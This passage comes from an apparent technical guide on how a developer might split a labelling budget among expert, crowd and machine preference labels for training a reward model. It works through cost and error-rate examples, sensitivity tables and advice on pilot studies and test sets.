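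They found that with $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because the money could not buy enough correct ones to train on. With $256 to $512, a mixture worked best. With $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only correct labels. The table gives their results on three of the tasks.

| Budget | Cheap share of labels in the best mix | Accuracy | Accuracy if uncertain examples get the correct labels |
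|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, 90% of the labels were cheap, but they used about half of the money. When the budget was $1,025, cheap labels made up 30% of the total and used about 4% of the money.

Choosing uncertain examples to receive the correct labels helped at only one of these budgets, by two percentage points, and results varied by one to two points between runs. Putting two worked examples in the prompt helped more at $65, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%.

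The budgets at which the regimes change probably don't carry over to expert preference labels. Mallen and Belrose studied tasks that the larger model had mostly learned before the experiment, so a few correct labels were enough to bring out that knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge after training on ten correct labels. A model that doesn't know what a tax lawyer looks for in an answer may need far more. The budgets also leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the model that produced the cheap labels.

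In a later test on preference pairs, *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human data, at an estimated $1.30 a pair, and on machine data, at one or two cents a pair. On general helpfulness, machine data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data caught up only at $13,000, where it beat the best machine result for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summaries.

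Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between the two sources, and no split did better on average than the better source alone. This seems to contradict the mixed regime, but Mallen and Belrose trained on the cheap labels first and the correct ones last, while Banerjee and colleagues combined both in a single training run. Even with 95% of the money spent on human labels, machine-labelled pairs on helpfulness outnumbered human-labelled ones by about seven to one, so the machine labels may have outweighed the human ones. A developer who mixes labels should probably train on the expert ones last or give them more weight, as RLTHF did by counting each human label four times.

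The comparison provides little evidence about experts, because none of the human data came from specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The machine data also included machine-written prompts and answers, so the two sources differed in more than their labels. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small number of well-chosen human labels would improve on machine data more cheaply.

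### Three ways to spend $20,000

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs and $20,000. Experts charge $15 a label and are right 95% of the time. Crowd votes cost $0.50 and are right 75% of the time. A reward model labels every pair for free and is right 80% of the time. Expert labels for every pair would cost $150,000, so the developer considers three plans:

- **Targeted experts.** Keep the machine labels and spend everything on expert labels for the pairs where the reward model is least certain. Assume that 45% of those pairs have a wrong machine label.
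- **Crowd with checks.** Buy three crowd votes for each pair, which costs $15,000, and have experts relabel a random sample with the rest.
- **Targeted experts with checks.** Follow the first plan, but use 200 of the expert labels to check a random sample of the remaining pairs.

A majority of three such votes is right 84.4% of the time, so the crowd leaves about 1,562 wrong labels before any checks.

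| | Targeted experts | Crowd with checks | Targeted experts with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels at the start | 2,000 | 1,562 | 2,000 |
| Expert labels | 1,333 targeted | 333 random | 1,133 targeted, 200 random |
| Wrong labels that experts replace | 600 | 52 | 510 + 34 |
| Experts' own mistakes | 67 | 17 | 57 + 10 |
| Wrong labels at the end | 1,467 | 1,527 | 1,523 |
| Final error rate | 14.7% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
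| Margin on the error rate of the unchecked labels | No estimate | About 4 points | About 5 points |

The margins treat the expert's label as correct. Allowing for the experts' own mistakes adds about one point to each.

The three plans are too close to rank by their effect on training. When Luo and colleagues trained a language model with ordinary DPO, randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered its win rate from 50.0% to 45.9%. At that rate, the 0.6-point gap between the best and worst plans would lower the win rate by about a quarter of a point, and repeated training runs typically differed by more than that.

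The plans differ more in what the developer knows about label accuracy at the end. With targeted experts alone, 16% of the 8,667 unexamined labels are wrong, but the developer couldn't tell from the experts' work if the figure were 30% instead. Moving 200 expert labels from targeted pairs to random checks leaves 56 more wrong labels in the data. That small increase is worth accepting to find out whether the assumption of 80% accuracy was right.

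### Where the order changes

Small changes in the assumptions can change which plan is best. Each row below changes one assumption and gives the final error rates.

| Change | Targeted experts | Crowd with checks | Targeted experts with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| Crowd votes are right 70% of the time | 14.7% | 21.0% | 15.2% |
| Crowd votes are right 80% of the time | 14.7% | 10.2% | 15.2% |
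| 30% of targeted pairs have a wrong machine label | 16.7% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| Experts are right on 85% of targeted pairs | 16.0% | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| An expert label costs $10 | 12.0% | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| An expert label costs $30 | 17.3% | 15.4% | 17.9% |

Crowd accuracy matters most. Changing it by five points either way changes the crowd plan's error rate by more than any other row changes any plan's error rate. The crowd plan does better than targeted experts once workers are right more than about 76% of the time. In a specialist subject where workers are right only 60% of the time, three votes per label would leave about 35% of the labels wrong, a far higher error rate than that of the free machine labels.

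Targeted experts beat the crowd only if more than about 40% of the targeted pairs have a wrong machine label. The assumed 45% is optimistic. A well-calibrated reward model gives its preferred answer at least a 50% chance, so it can't be wrong on more than half of the pairs it is least certain about. To reach 45%, the model would have to give both answers nearly equal chances on almost all of the 1,333 pairs. If the rule for choosing pairs did no better than random choice, only 20% of the targeted pairs would have a wrong machine label, and the plan would leave 18% of the labels wrong.

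Experts may also make more mistakes on the uncertain pairs they are sent. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a labeller's error rate rises with the model's uncertainty about an example, citing earlier evidence that uncertain examples get more wrong labels. If experts' accuracy on the targeted pairs falls to 90%, targeted experts and the crowd tie at 15.3%.

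The break-even price for an expert label is about $17. At the lawyers' effective price of $67, $20,000 would buy 299 targeted labels and leave 18.8% of labels wrong. The crowd plan would leave 15.5% wrong, but the budget would cover only 75 expert checks, so the margin of error on its measured error rate would be about eight percentage points. The $10 row probably understates the error rates of the targeted plans, because selecting 2,000 pairs means going further down the ranked list, where fewer labels are wrong.

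### Combining all three kinds of label

The crowd plan ignores the free machine labels, although they can replace one of the three votes. They also show where the crowd's help is most needed. A combined design could work like this:

1. Buy one crowd vote for every pair, for $5,000. It matches the machine label on 6,500 pairs, and 92% of those labels are right.
2. Buy a second vote for the other 3,500 pairs, for $1,750, and accept the answer with two votes out of three, counting the machine's. About 1,375 labels are now wrong.
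3. Spend the remaining $13,250 on 883 expert labels. Send experts 683 of the pairs on which both workers contradicted the machine, where 31% of the labels are wrong.
4. Use the other 200 expert labels to check a random sample of the remaining pairs.

This leaves about 1,184 wrong labels, or 11.8%, clearly fewer than any of the three simpler plans. The improvement comes from using two sources whose mistakes differ. Candès and colleagues found a similar benefit when they labelled the political leaning of articles with an error limit of 5%. GPT-4o's labels alone saved 14% of the expert labels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's alone saved 8%. The saving rose to 42% when they trained a small model to choose between the two for each article and to estimate how reliable the chosen label was.

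The combined design depends on workers being reasonably accurate. When two workers who are each right two-thirds of the time agree, the odds that they are right are 4 to 1, the same as for a machine that is right 80% of the time. If the workers are less accurate than that, the developer should keep the machine label even when both contradict it. The developer can still use their votes to choose which pairs to send to an expert.

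Shared mistakes are a bigger risk. Suppose the workers and the machine all choose the wrong answer on one pair in ten, perhaps because it is longer, while their overall accuracy stays the same. The final error rate rises to 13.7%. That is still below the simpler plans' original error rates, but about seven in ten of the remaining errors follow one pattern, which a reward model can learn. The experts' targeted labels miss all of these pairs because the workers and the machine agree on them. Only the random checks can reveal the problem, and about 22 of the 200 would do so.

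Training can treat machine labels as uncertain. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, a language model trains on people's labels for selected pairs and on an AI model's predicted probabilities for the rest.

### Choosing a plan with a small pilot

Having experts label only the doubtful pairs makes sense when the developer already has a recent random sample showing how often the machine is wrong, and experts are cheap enough to label a large share of those pairs. Crowd labels with expert spot checks suit subjects that laypeople can judge, especially when experts are expensive. For a specialist subject with an untested reward model, it is safer to have experts label the doubtful pairs and do random checks. Adding crowd votes is worthwhile if workers are right more than about two-thirds of the time and don't make the same mistakes as the machine.

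The developer can't know these things in advance, and a ratio from another project is a poor guide. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested 15 combinations of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 machine labels on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Its rule for choosing what to label beat a simpler one in every combination, but its lead shrank as the number of machine labels grew. Combinations with the same ratio of human to machine labels could have very different gains.

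A pilot should measure:

- how often single crowd votes and votes of three match the experts, separately for each subject;
- how often the machine is wrong on random pairs and on pairs that the selection rule picks;
- how often the crowd and the machine make the same mistake;
- how often experts agree with each other on both kinds of pair;
- how long experts take on each kind, and how many pairs the developer has to discard.

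The pilot needs all three kinds of label on the same pairs, or it cannot show whether their mistakes overlap. In *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), a developer can buy a cheap judgement alone or pay more to get the correct answer as well, so every item with a correct answer also has a cheap judgement.

For the invented project, experts could label 100 random pairs and 100 of the least certain ones, for $3,000. A second expert label on half of these pairs and three crowd votes on every pair would add $1,800. The first 200 expert labels remain useful whichever plan the developer chooses, so the pilot's extra cost is closer to $1,800.

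A pilot this small can rule out a bad plan but can't show which of two similar plans is better. Three votes from workers who are right 60% of the time would match the correct label on about 65 of the 100 random pairs, compared with 84 if workers are right 75% of the time, which is a large enough difference to notice. But if 45 of the 100 uncertain pairs have a wrong machine label, the true share could be from 35% to 55%, which includes the 40% break-even point. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 380 expert labels, or $5,700, which is too much to spend on choosing between plans with nearly the same results.

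None of these plans sets money aside for testing the finished reward model. A separate test set of 400 expert labels would cost $6,000, almost a third of the budget. Each of those labels should go to a different pair. Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to find the better of two classifiers with noisy labels is to buy one label each for more examples, instead of taking a majority vote on fewer. This applies to reward models because a reward model acts as a classifier when it picks the better of two answers. A developer who can afford 1,200 expert judgements to compare two reward models should therefore buy one judgement on each of 1,200 pairs rather than three on each of 400.
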